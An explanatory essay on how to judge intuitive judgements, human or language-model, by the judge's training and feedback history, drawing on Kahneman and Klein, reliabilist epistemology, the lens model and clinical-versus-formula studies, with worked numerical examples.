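# Judging the reliability of intuitive judgements from training and feedback history

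## What intuitive judgements are and why their origin might matter

An intuitive judgement is an answer that a person or machine (the judge) produces without an explicit derivation that others can check. A chess master sees a strong move at a glance, a doctor feels that a patient is sicker than the test results indicate, and a language model (a program that produces text) names a diagnosis in one line. Someone deciding whether to believe such an answer has no steps to check, but can still ask how the judge acquired the ability to give it. Two cases with opposite results show why that might be worth asking.

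Nurses in neonatal intensive care, who look after premature and very sick newborns, can sometimes tell that an infant is developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests come back positive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), describes a 1993 study in which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed such nurses. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. When the interviewers took them through particular incidents, they described a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and wrote a training programme for newcomers.

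The other case comes from Kahneman's own work in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army using field tests, other observations and a personal interview. Kahneman (2011), in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, describes one test in which eight strangers had to use a long log to get over a wall without letting the log or any man touch the wall. He and a colleague noted who took charge, who sulked and who gave up, and felt they could clearly see each man's nature. Every few months they compared their forecasts with ratings from commanders at the officer school. The forecasts were barely better than guesses, yet the assessors felt almost as sure about the next batch of candidates. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity.

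If anything, the army psychologists could explain their judgements better than the nurses could, because they had reasons for each one and the nurses at first had only a feeling. Kahneman and Klein concluded that correct intuitions feel no different from intuitions with a poor source.

### Intuition as recognition

Both men accept a definition from Herbert Simon, who studied chess players and wrote early computer models of human thought. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. A small child recognises a dog without being able to list what makes it one, and on this account the nurse recognises a sick infant in the same way. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns.

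The definition demystifies intuition and explains why its origin could matter. If an intuitive answer is retrieved from memory, its quality depends on what the judge has stored there and on whether the cue is actually associated with the answer. The judge's past determined both before the present case came up.

The recognition-primed decision model describes how recognising a situation leads to a decision. It comes from a study of fire officers, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents and identified 156 points at which more than one course of action was open. They found officers weighing options against each other at fewer than 12 per cent of those points. At 127 of them, the officer had matched the situation to earlier experience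 and taken the action that went with it. Many officers denied having made a decision at all.

One rescue shows the steps. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign, off a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander recognised the type of situation from the cues, and this brought to mind a standard option, a harness that straps on from the front. He imagined using it, but the woman was face down and turning her would have endangered her and his crew. He then considered the next standard device, a strap, and rejected it for the same reason. He tried and failed to think of a simple new way to use the strap, then thought of the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. It worked when he imagined using it, so he sent for it. He made the decision in less than a minute and never compared two options side by side.

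In this model, therefore, the decision maker uses cues to recognise a familiar pattern, and the pattern suggests a single option. The decision maker simulates that option mentally, then carries it out, modifies it, or rejects it and considers the next. The pattern also creates expectations, and a violation of them can itself be a cue. Another officer sprayed water on what he took to be the seat of a house fire. The water had too little effect, and the room was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered his men out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues attributed it to a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water.

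These stories are evidence of how officers decide, but much weaker evidence of how often they decide well. The interviewers relied on memory, inferred some of the answers themselves, and wrote that they were concerned with the decision process, not its correctness. The overpass rescue nearly failed because the belt was made for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat. The woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope, which had never come to mind, would have worked better.

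### Answers that come from somewhere else

An answer can come to mind just as quickly when the judge has no relevant skill. Psychologists trace many such answers to heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work well but sometimes produce large, systematic errors. In the best-known demonstration, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people are asked what the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind at once. The right answer is five, since a ten-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at top American universities got this wrong, as did about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones, although checking the answer takes seconds.

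A second puzzle is closer to professional life. Julie, a graduating senior, read fluently at the age of four. What is her grade average? Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. But the age at which someone learns to read correlates only weakly with final grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average. The standard explanation is attribute substitution, in which a person facing a hard question answers an easier one without noticing the switch. Kahneman explains his army forecasts the same way. The assessors had to predict how a man would perform in training and combat, but they answered a question about how he behaved during an hour with a log.

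Heuristics and skilled recognition both draw on memory, and both quickly produce a single answer with no sign of where it came from. A person therefore has little basis for telling which process produced a given judgement. The claim is only that heuristic answers deserve less trust than answers based on specific experience, not that they are always wrong.

### Two traditions and what they agreed on

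Klein belongs to the naturalistic decision making school, which studies experienced people at work and expects to learn from them. Kahneman helped to found the heuristics and biases school, whose scepticism about experts goes back to Paul Meehl's 1954 review. Meehl found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than clinicians did in almost every comparison. Klein and Kahneman spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed.

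The dispute was partly about how to measure expertise. Naturalistic researchers usually identify experts by the judgement of their peers, as when colleagues say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. Researchers on heuristics prefer to compare a professional's performance with that of the best formula using the same information. An experienced clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula, so the two schools can describe her differently and both be correct.

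Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. First, the environment must offer valid cues, meaning that things the judge could observe are stably related to the events to be judged. Second, the judge must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, but there is probably no public information that predicts the price of a particular stock, because the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to develop skill eventually if both conditions hold, and think an accurate intuition can only be luck if either fails.

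The opening cases fit this pattern. Infants who are falling ill show signs of it, and a nurse who has looked after many of them has had the chance to connect those signs with what followed. The army assessors got repeated feedback but could learn little from it, because who stood nearest the wall was partly chance and the assessors could see almost nothing that would later matter to a soldier's career.

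From this, Kahneman and Klein concluded that the safe way to estimate whether a judgement is accurate, one's own or someone else's, is to consider the validity of the environment and the judge's history of learning it. They argue that felt confidence is a poorer guide because it depends largely on how coherent the available information is, and flimsy information can be very coherent. The rule does not place learning history above measured results, which were what exposed the army forecasts. Kahneman and Klein based the rule on cases and earlier reviews, and ran no experiment in which outsiders rated people's learning histories and then checked whether the ratings predicted accuracy.

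Klein and Kahneman still disagreed on some points. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that decisions such as entering a market or buying a company have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, provided they then test them deliberately. Kahneman was warier of intuition about problems that are unique or nearly so, because experts are skilled in some domains but not others and do not know exactly where their skill ends. The two can therefore accept the same conditions and still disagree about a particular judgement, because they differ over how closely it has to resemble the cases the judge learned from.

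### Reliability and calibration

Calling a judge accurate can mean that the judge is reliable or well calibrated. Reliability is how often the judge is right in a specified class of cases. Calibration is how closely the judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right at that level of confidence.

Suppose three doctors each judge 200 patients, and each is right about 150 of them. All three are 75 per cent reliable. Dr Adams always says she is 95 per cent sure, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Dr Brown always says 75 per cent. He is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help anyone find his 50 mistakes. Dr Clark says 90 per cent for half her patients and is right about 90 of those 100. She says 60 per cent for the rest and is right about 60. She is also calibrated, and her patients can tell which of her judgements most need checking.

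Figures from a hospital study show why the class of cases has to be part of the definition. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019) recorded whether clinicians had a gut feeling that a child had a serious bacterial infection. They had the feeling about 23 of the 46 children who had such an infection and 19 of the 116 who did not. Taken as a prediction, the feeling was right for 120 of the 162 children, or 74 per cent. Predicting "no infection" every time would have been right for 116, or 72 per cent. The feeling did carry some information, and somewhat more when it came from certified paediatricians, who had it about 14 children, 9 of whom were infected.

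Family doctors see far fewer serious infections, and a similar feeling performs quite differently in their practice. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* behind late hospital admission, published in 2020, cites a study of children whose illness had looked mild on clinical assessment. Acting on gut feeling could have caught two of six missed cases but would also have raised 44 false alarms, so about one alarm in 23 would have been right.

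The story of the neonatal nurses comes with no such count. For a related interview study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, Miletello (1995) picked 14 expert nurses by their years in intensive care and their managers' nomination, which is again the peer standard. Such interviews can establish that real cues exist and that nurses use them, but not how often the same nurses worried about an infant who was well. As late as 2020, Hoops, Fackler and colleagues wrote in *How good is our diagnostic intuition?* that clinicians' intuition about bloodstream infection in critically ill children was unexplored.

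### How a language model comes by its answers

Machines that learn from examples raise the same question of origin, and language models are the most familiar of them. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions over a very large body of text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly.

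Developers then train the model on rewards. Often they ask raters to choose the better of two answers to the same request. They train a second model on those choices to score new answers, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. For some tasks, a program can replace the raters by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. The resulting settings contain no list of rules that a person could read.

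A model's unexplained answer resembles an intuition in a limited sense. It comes from dispositions shaped by past cases and feedback, without a derivation that others can check. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. A reader can assess that reasoning as an argument, but it may not be a faithful record of what produced the answer. An unexplained answer and an intuition are alike from the position of the person who has to decide whether to believe them. This similarity does not imply that the model has hunches or relies on the cues a nurse or a fire officer would use.

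Kahneman and Klein set their two conditions for human professionals, so applying them to language models requires a further argument. The closest their article comes to one is a list of conditions that a statistical algorithm should meet before anyone relies on it. These include an adequate set of variables, a criterion that people can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Tests provide a measurable criterion for code, at least for what they cover, but there is no comparable criterion for advice on a family quarrel.

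## How a training history counts as evidence of reliability

Kahneman and Klein advise people to judge an intuition by how the judge acquired it. This looks very much like the genetic fallacy, the mistake of evaluating a belief by its cause or origin instead of by the reasons for it. LibreTexts' textbook page *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of someone who insists that a senator's reasons must be faulty because she got her idea from a dream. Her reasons could still be good, and the way to find out is to examine them.

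The warning relies on the fact that a belief is true or false because of its content. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of believing that the cat is on the mat. If the cat is there, the belief is true whether perception or a blow to the head caused it. Similarly, a politician may take a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would otherwise reject her. This does not show that her position is wrong, nor would it show that she was right if taking the position had hurt her campaign.

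But Klement thinks the textbook rule is too simple, because some origins of beliefs are connected with truth. If a process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones, and it produced this belief, then the belief is probably true. For example, someone with good eyesight who sees a cat in daylight from a few feet away is very likely right. This argument is strong, though not a proof, and its premises are entirely about how the belief came about.

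Showing that a belief has an unreliable origin usually doesn't show that it is false, because unreliable processes are normally just haphazard. Klement's example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is therefore right about half the time. A belief's origin would make it probably false only if the process were "anti-reliable", meaning that it produced more false beliefs than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare, and his examples include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

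Suppose that one patient in ten has an infection, and that three judges each say whether a patient has it. Each judge is equally accurate with infected and healthy patients. If a judge who is right 80 per cent of the time says yes, the probability of infection rises from 10 to 31 per cent. A yes from a judge who is right half the time leaves it at 10 per cent, and a yes from a judge who is right only 20 per cent of the time lowers it to about 3 per cent. Discovering that a judge has been guessing is therefore a reason to return to one's earlier estimate, not to believe the opposite of what she said. Even the most accurate of the three is wrong more often than right when she says yes, because the infection is rare, so her reliability has to be combined with what is already known about the case.

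### When origin stops mattering

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar's argument may still be valid, and anyone can check it. An intuitive judgement resembles testimony because it comes with no derivation to check. If the judge later offers evidence, people can assess it on its merits, and the judge's past matters less.

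This is roughly the position of Yudkowsky (2008) in *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on reasoning for a general audience. He finds it odd to call all reasoning from a belief's origins a fallacy, since the causes of a belief determine whether it is systematically reliable. People trust a move by the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand how its program searches, even though they cannot search all those positions themselves. He thinks the fallacy is to treat a belief's original cause as if it were all the evidence now available. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since established the structure so firmly that it would not matter even if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist.

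Yudkowsky therefore lets an idea's origins count as evidence when there are no technical arguments to consider first. He warns that someone who stops trusting a source tends to keep the ideas that came from it and find new support for them. He advises such a person to reopen the question rather than simply adopt the opposite view, since a claim isn't false just because it came from a bad source.

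People often have to infer the history too. Klement imagines being sure, before 2004, that Athens would host that year's Olympics, with no memory of learning it. He knows that he does not form such beliefs at random, so the best explanation is that he read it somewhere reliable. New facts about a belief's origin can undermine such an inference. A mathematician who is usually right about her proofs has some reason to trust a new one, but less if she finished it under great stress or pressure to publish. Such facts weaken the case for the belief without showing that it is false. Philosophers use debunking arguments against moral intuitions in the same way.

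### A worked example

An observer has to combine evidence about a judge's past with evidence from tests, and a simple statistical model shows how. In this example, one judge has had long practice with prompt, accurate feedback, and another has had little of either. Before any tests, the observer describes each judge's accuracy with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a proportion. Its two parameters behave like counts of imaginary right and wrong answers. The well-trained judge gets Beta(8,2), as if the observer had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones, and the poorly trained judge gets Beta(5,5).

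The expected accuracy is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, which gives 0.80 for the well-trained judge, Beta(8,2), and 0.50 for the other, Beta(5,5). Both estimates are quite uncertain. The probability of being right less than half the time is about 2 per cent for the well-trained judge and 50 per cent for the other.

The observer then tests both judges and adds the real counts to the imaginary ones. If each gets 12 of 20 cases right, the estimate for the well-trained judge is (8 + 12) / (10 + 20), or 0.67. For the other judge it is (5 + 12) / (10 + 20), or 0.57.

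| Test result for each judge | Estimate, good history | Estimate, poor history |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 right of 20 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 120 right of 200 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Training history makes up a third of the estimate of accuracy after 20 tests and less than 5 per cent after 200. Its influence shrinks because the observer uses it only to estimate accuracy, which a long test record measures directly. With such a record, knowing how the judge became accurate adds almost nothing to the estimate for further cases of the kind tested.

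The numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends on how firmly the observer holds the initial estimate. Beta(80,20) also has an average of 0.80, but it treats the history as worth 100 observations instead of ten. After 12 right answers out of 20, the estimate would still be 0.77, and after 120 out of 200 it would be 0.67. Giving the history the weight of 100 observations would be appropriate if people with this training had nearly always been about equally accurate, and ten would be appropriate if their accuracy had varied a lot. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions don't supply such figures, so an observer who uses them has to find or guess how much accuracy varies among judges with similar histories.

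All this assumes that the next case resembles the tested ones. Suppose the 200 tests involved adult patients and the next patient is a newborn. The observer might decide that each adult case provides only a tenth as much evidence about newborns as a newborn case would. The 200 tests then count as 20, and the estimates return to 0.67 and 0.57. If adult cases provide no evidence about newborns, the estimates return to 0.80 and 0.50.

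Even those figures are reasonable only if the judge's training history is relevant to newborns. A figure of 0.80 would be unjustified for a doctor trained only on adults, however excellent that training was. History becomes more important again for unfamiliar cases because it may include practice that the tests did not cover, or show that the judge's success depended on a cue that the new cases lack. If it does neither, then neither the history nor the test results are evidence of how reliable the judge will be on those cases.

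A large number of tests can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies the methods of software reliability engineering to language models and points out that a reliability estimate is biased if the mix of test cases differs from the mix in actual use. If the test results depend on each other, 2,000 of them may contain far less information than 2,000 independent results.

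### Process reliabilism and the clairvoyant

Some philosophers treat origins as more than evidence and think that whether a belief is justified depends on how the believer came to hold it. Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version of this view, process reliabilism, in his 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?* The simplest form of the theory is that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman left the required success rate vague. It has to be well above one half but need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

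The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates the motivation for reliabilism with a man named Arthur. He justifiably believes two things that together imply a third, but he believes the third only because he wants it to be true. That belief seems unjustified because the good reasons he has for it didn't cause it. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning usually don't. Goldman proposed that the reliability of these latter processes is what justifies the beliefs they produce.

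Simple reliabilism counts a belief as justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his own power or anyone else's. Norman has a hunch that the President is in New York, and he believes it. The hunch is correct and comes from his clairvoyance, so the theory counts his belief as justified. BonJour thinks it is irrational. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to drop the hunch.

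Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman has evidence against his hunch. A clairvoyant man would surely have noticed that he had beliefs he couldn't explain and that they were confirmed. Norman has noticed nothing like this, so he should conclude that he probably isn't clairvoyant. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, tests this reply with Baby Norman, a clairvoyant infant who believes that his father is in the kitchen. The baby is too young for the absence of such evidence to count against his belief. Beddor is inclined to call the belief justified, but other philosophers still find something wrong with it.

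The reply creates a difficulty for reliabilists, because it makes justification depend partly on evidence. Beddor gives the example of Dina, who sees a red sculpture in good light. A staff member mistakenly tells her that it is white and lit by red lamps. Her eyesight is as reliable as before, but she no longer seems justified in calling the sculpture red. Reliabilists want to explain why without relying on an unexplained notion of evidence, but they disagree about how. Beddor thinks some combination of reliabilism and an evidence-based theory is the most promising approach.

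Two other replies concern the origin of Norman's ability. Goldman later suggested that people keep something like mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on past success. Clairvoyance resembles methods on the bad list, so people condemn Norman's belief even after being told that his method works. This explains the reaction but does not show that it is correct. Jack Lyons requires that an intuitive belief come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, and he suspects that Norman's power came from something like a brain operation or radioactive waste. Beddor answers with the case of Noramoon, who was born without the clairvoyance her species evolved but gained an even better version an hour later from radioactive waste. Beddor finds her belief as justified as her relatives', which suggests that an odd origin is not the whole problem.

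### The chicken-sexer, and who knows about the record

Philosophers often discuss Norman alongside a chicken-sexer, who sorts day-old chicks by sex quickly and very accurately. Hatcheries do employ chicken-sexers, but the one in the philosophers' example cannot say which cues she uses, or is wrong about them. Many philosophers are more willing to say that she has knowledge than that Norman does, although neither can explain their answers.

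One likely reason is that people find it hard to imagine the sexer without a history of training and feedback. Someone corrected her as she learned, and once the chicks grew up, her employer would have noticed many cockerels among the hens. If nobody had ever confirmed her answers or checked her work, she would seem much more like Norman. The sexer therefore does not show that reliability is enough by itself, because in the ordinary version of her story other people have good evidence that she is reliable, and she probably does too.

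An observer who knew that Norman's past hunches had all been right should expect to find the President in New York. The observer can draw this inference without settling the dispute over whether Norman's own belief is justified. But if nobody knows that a hunch has a reliable origin, that origin gives no one a reason to believe the hunch.

Norman could discover his power by comparing his hunches with newspapers, but not by simply counting the hunches as correct. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who makes this mistake with her fuel gauge. Each time the gauge shows "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable. But she has never checked the tank in any other way, and her procedure could never have shown the gauge to be wrong. An expert who treats her own later impressions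 as confirmation of her earlier ones makes the same mistake.

Reliabilism also faces a problem about people who reason well in a deceptive environment. In Beddor's example, an evil demon causes all of Renée's experiences, which are exactly like an ordinary person's. Her perceptual beliefs are false, yet most people feel that she is justified in holding them. Some reliabilists say she is blameless but not justified. Others assess her perception by how well it works in normal conditions, but they then have to define "normal". Whichever answer is right, the same way of forming beliefs can be reliable in one environment and unreliable in another, so a report on someone's training is incomplete unless it also describes the environment in which that person now has to judge.

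### Which class of cases?

Even with a complete history, an observer has to decide which past judgements to compare with the present one. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, made this difficulty one of the main objections to reliabilism. Their example is Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree nearby. The events in her eyes and brain that caused the belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. To assess how reliable her judgement is, an observer has to treat it as an instance of some repeatable type.

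The process that produced Smith's belief belongs to many types. Smith used vision, identified a tree by the shape of its leaves, and classified a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last method sounds very unreliable, but the obstruction was a window pane. Each type has its own success rate, so we can't use reliabilism to judge Smith's belief until we specify which type counts.

Whether a track record supports a judgement can depend on which past judgements are counted. In an invented case, a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole on a child's foot and immediately says that it is harmless. Her hospital has followed up 1,000 of her quick judgements and found 900 correct, or 90 per cent. She made 200 of them from photographs and got 156 right, or 78 per cent. Twenty of the photographs showed feet, and she was right about 12 of those, or 60 per cent. Only three showed a child's foot,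 and she was right about all three. The child's parents want a second opinion if the chance that she is right is below 75 per cent. They would accept her answer if they went by all her judgements or all those from photographs, seek a second opinion if they went by photographs of feet, and accept her answer if they went by photographs of children's feet.

Conee and Feldman require a principled rule for choosing the type of process. Without one, the theory is like claiming that horses of "the suitable type" win races, then deciding which type is suitable after seeing the winner. The rule must also give plausible verdicts and use reliability itself, without implicitly relying on how good the believer's evidence is. They think no proposal meets all these conditions.

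One proposal is to classify belief-forming processes by the types that people ordinarily name. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had done it. The answers tended to agree, and judgements about reliability correlated with judgements about justification. This is some evidence about how people think, but ordinary types can be too broad to sort good beliefs from bad ones. Conee and Feldman point out that a hasty glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the yard, but not exactly how many leaves it has.

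Other philosophers look to psychology for more precise types. Lyons proposes specifying every mental procedure that contributed to the belief and the conditions, such as lighting and attention, that affect how those procedures work. This excludes irrelevant details like the colour of Smith's socks, but the type can become too narrow. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who counts the distinctive notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he superstitiously regards as the magic number for elms. If only elms ever look exactly like that to him, a type limited to that exact sight will never produce an error, and his superstition will count as perfectly reliable.

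James Beebe proposes a statistical solution. It starts with all the cases in which people use the same mental procedure, and keeps dividing them as long as a division changes the success rate. The right class is the broadest one that contains the present case and cannot be divided further in this way. Critics reply that this method either fails to pick out one class or continues until the class contains only right answers or only wrong ones. Mark Heller instead lets the context of the conversation determine the relevant type of process. Conee and Feldman object that a speaker may have the wrong process in mind, as when an onlooker thinks Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse when in fact she recognised its song.

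Some reliabilists answer that everybody faces the generality problem. Michael Bishop argues that any theory needs a solution if it lets people justify a belief by knowing that they reasoned reliably. *The specificity of the generality problem* (Conee, 2013) disputes his argument. Goldman adds that people evaluate processes all the time without defining them precisely. Someone who sees a friend sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is fairly reliable without being able to describe it.

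Goldman's point is more useful for making a prediction than for a theory of justification. The parents need a reasonable estimate for this photograph, not the one correct description of the dermatologist's mental process, and they can use a broad class and a narrow one together. The dermatologist was right about 144 of the 180 photographs that did not show feet, or 80 per cent. If, as in the earlier example, the parents give that rate the weight of ten cases and add her 12 right answers out of 20 on feet, they get an estimated accuracy of 0.67. On that estimate they should get a second opinion.

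The weight of ten reflects an assumption about how much her accuracy varies from one part of the body to another, which could be tested with a larger record. The parents also need some knowledge of skin to decide that they should assess her accuracy separately for feet but not for each day of the week. Three successes with children's feet are too few to settle whether they should assess her accuracy separately for children.

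### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to scientific computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than any person can follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following those steps if the simulation is a reliable process. They name four grounds for thinking a simulation is reliable: formal checks of the program and comparisons with measurements; tests of whether the results survive changes in assumptions; the history of successful and unsuccessful simulations; and expert knowledge. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), Durán extends the view to machine learning and looks for signs of reliability in how people specify, code, use, maintain and evaluate an algorithm.

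Andrew Smart and colleagues argued in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) that a good success rate does not give the moral justification needed for decisions that seriously affect people. The generality problem also arises, since one algorithm can belong to many classes with different success rates. Similarly, Zhao notes that two people can run the same program and face different risks of failure, because one often enters inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. A claim about reliability therefore has to specify the use and what counts as a failure. Zhao offers this as part of a research agenda, not as a tested method for language models.

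A program's development history can mislead in the same way. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent about one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that appears every five years. A long list of corrected faults is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless it records how often users would have met them.

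## Whether the environment contains anything to learn

A judge can practise for decades and learn nothing if what she can observe has no connection with what she is trying to predict. The validity of the cues in the environment, Kahneman and Klein's first condition, is therefore the first thing to examine in a training history.

A highly valid environment can still be very uncertain. Poker counts as highly valid because a skilled player can recognise favourable bets, even though many of them lose. Validity also varies between questions within the same profession. A financial analyst may have good evidence about whether a company will succeed commercially, but none about whether its shares are underpriced.

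### The lens model

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed treating a judgement and the event it concerns as two separate functions of the same cues. This is called the lens model because the cues stand between the judge and the event like a lens.

An admissions officer might predict applicants' first-year university marks from three cues, namely their school marks, a test score and an essay. After the students finish the year, a researcher can fit two formulas by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to a given set of numbers. The researcher fits one formula to the students' actual marks and the other to the officer's predictions. The second formula describes how the officer weighs the cues in practice, which may differ from how she thinks she weighs them.

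The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, relates her accuracy to these two formulas:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Each letter stands for a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

- r is achievement, the correlation between the officer's predictions and the actual marks.
- Re is environmental predictability, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the actual marks.
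- Rs is consistency, or how closely the officer's predictions follow her own formula. It is low if she treats similar applicants differently.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if she weighs the cues roughly as she should.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if she has noticed something useful that the researcher's list of cues, or a simple weighted sum, leaves out.

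Suppose that C is 0, G is 0.9 and Rs is 0.8. If Re is 0.8, the officer's achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.58. If Re is 0.3, it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.22. The difference comes from the environment, since she is equally skilled in both cases.

These correlations are easier to interpret as the share of student pairs that the officer ranks correctly. If predictions and marks both follow a bell curve, an achievement of 0.58 means that she picks the better of two random students about 70 per cent of the time, and 0.22 means that she does so about 57 per cent of the time. Even with perfect weights and perfect consistency, she would rank only about 60 per cent of pairs correctly in the second environment.

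A poor record does not show which term caused it. An officer with a G of 0.34 in the predictable environment would also have an achievement of about 0.22. She could improve much by learning better weights, while her colleague in the unpredictable environment is already close to the highest achievement possible there.

A low Re also does not prove that there is nothing to learn, because Re depends on which cues the researcher listed. A researcher who took her list from the medical literature would have missed some of the cues the neonatal nurses used and underestimated how predictable infections were. If Re is 0.3 and C is also 0.3, the officer's achievement rises from 0.22 to 0.39, so she does better than the best weighted sum of the listed cues.

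### Formulas against professionals

Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies favoured formulas over clinicians for predicting outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought clinicians did worse partly because they neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is among similar people.

A much larger review, published by Grove and colleagues in 2000, had more even results. Kahneman and Klein report that it covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas and other mechanical methods were more accurate in 63 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference, so clinicians did at least as well in just over half. The formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college performance, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

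These results do not show that clinicians overlook obvious signs. Kahneman and Klein point out that none of the studies found clinicians missing a highly valid cue that a formula used. Most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too.

Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study helps to explain what the clinicians were doing wrong. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The full set contained 861 patients with independent diagnoses. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, using the test's 11 scales. When the clinicians and their formulas judged new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to.

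This result, known as bootstrapping, is surprising because each formula was built only to imitate a clinician, without using the correct diagnoses. The formula had the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same profile. People given the same information twice often reach different conclusions, and Kahneman and Klein think this random variation is the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. In the lens model, replacing the officer with her own formula raises Rs to 1, which increases achievement from 0.58 to 0.72 in the predictable environment and from 0.22 to 0.27 in the other.

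But consistency is useless without some validity. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) gives the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars, although her predictions have nothing to do with what happens.

Inconsistency does more damage when the cues are weak, because sensible predictions then lie close together. If school marks hardly predict university marks, the officer should predict something near the average for everyone, and a small fluctuation in her judgement can reverse the order of two applicants. Suppose her random error has a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the students' marks in both environments, and her predictions are otherwise ideal. When Re is 0.8, her consistency is 0.94 and she loses about 6 per cent of the achievable correlation. When Re is 0.3, her consistency is only 0.71 and she loses about 29 per cent.

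Formulas fitted to real outcomes can also use cues too weak for a person to notice, because statistical analysis can find them. If a sign raises the chance of relapse from 50 to 55 per cent, a clinician who has seen 100 patients with the sign and 100 without it has about a one-in-four chance of seeing no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction. A statistician with 5,000 records of each kind would almost certainly find the difference.

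Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, tested these ideas on five decades of lens model research. Their working paper combines 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 individual judgements, while *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the published version, covers 249 environments. These are the averages in the working paper:

| Quantity | Average |
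|---|---|
| Achievement, r | 0.55 |
| Matching, G | 0.81 |
| Predictability, Re | 0.79 |
| Consistency, Rs | 0.80 |
| Unexplained agreement, C | 0.05 |
| Estimated accuracy of judges' own formulas, G·Re | 0.64 |

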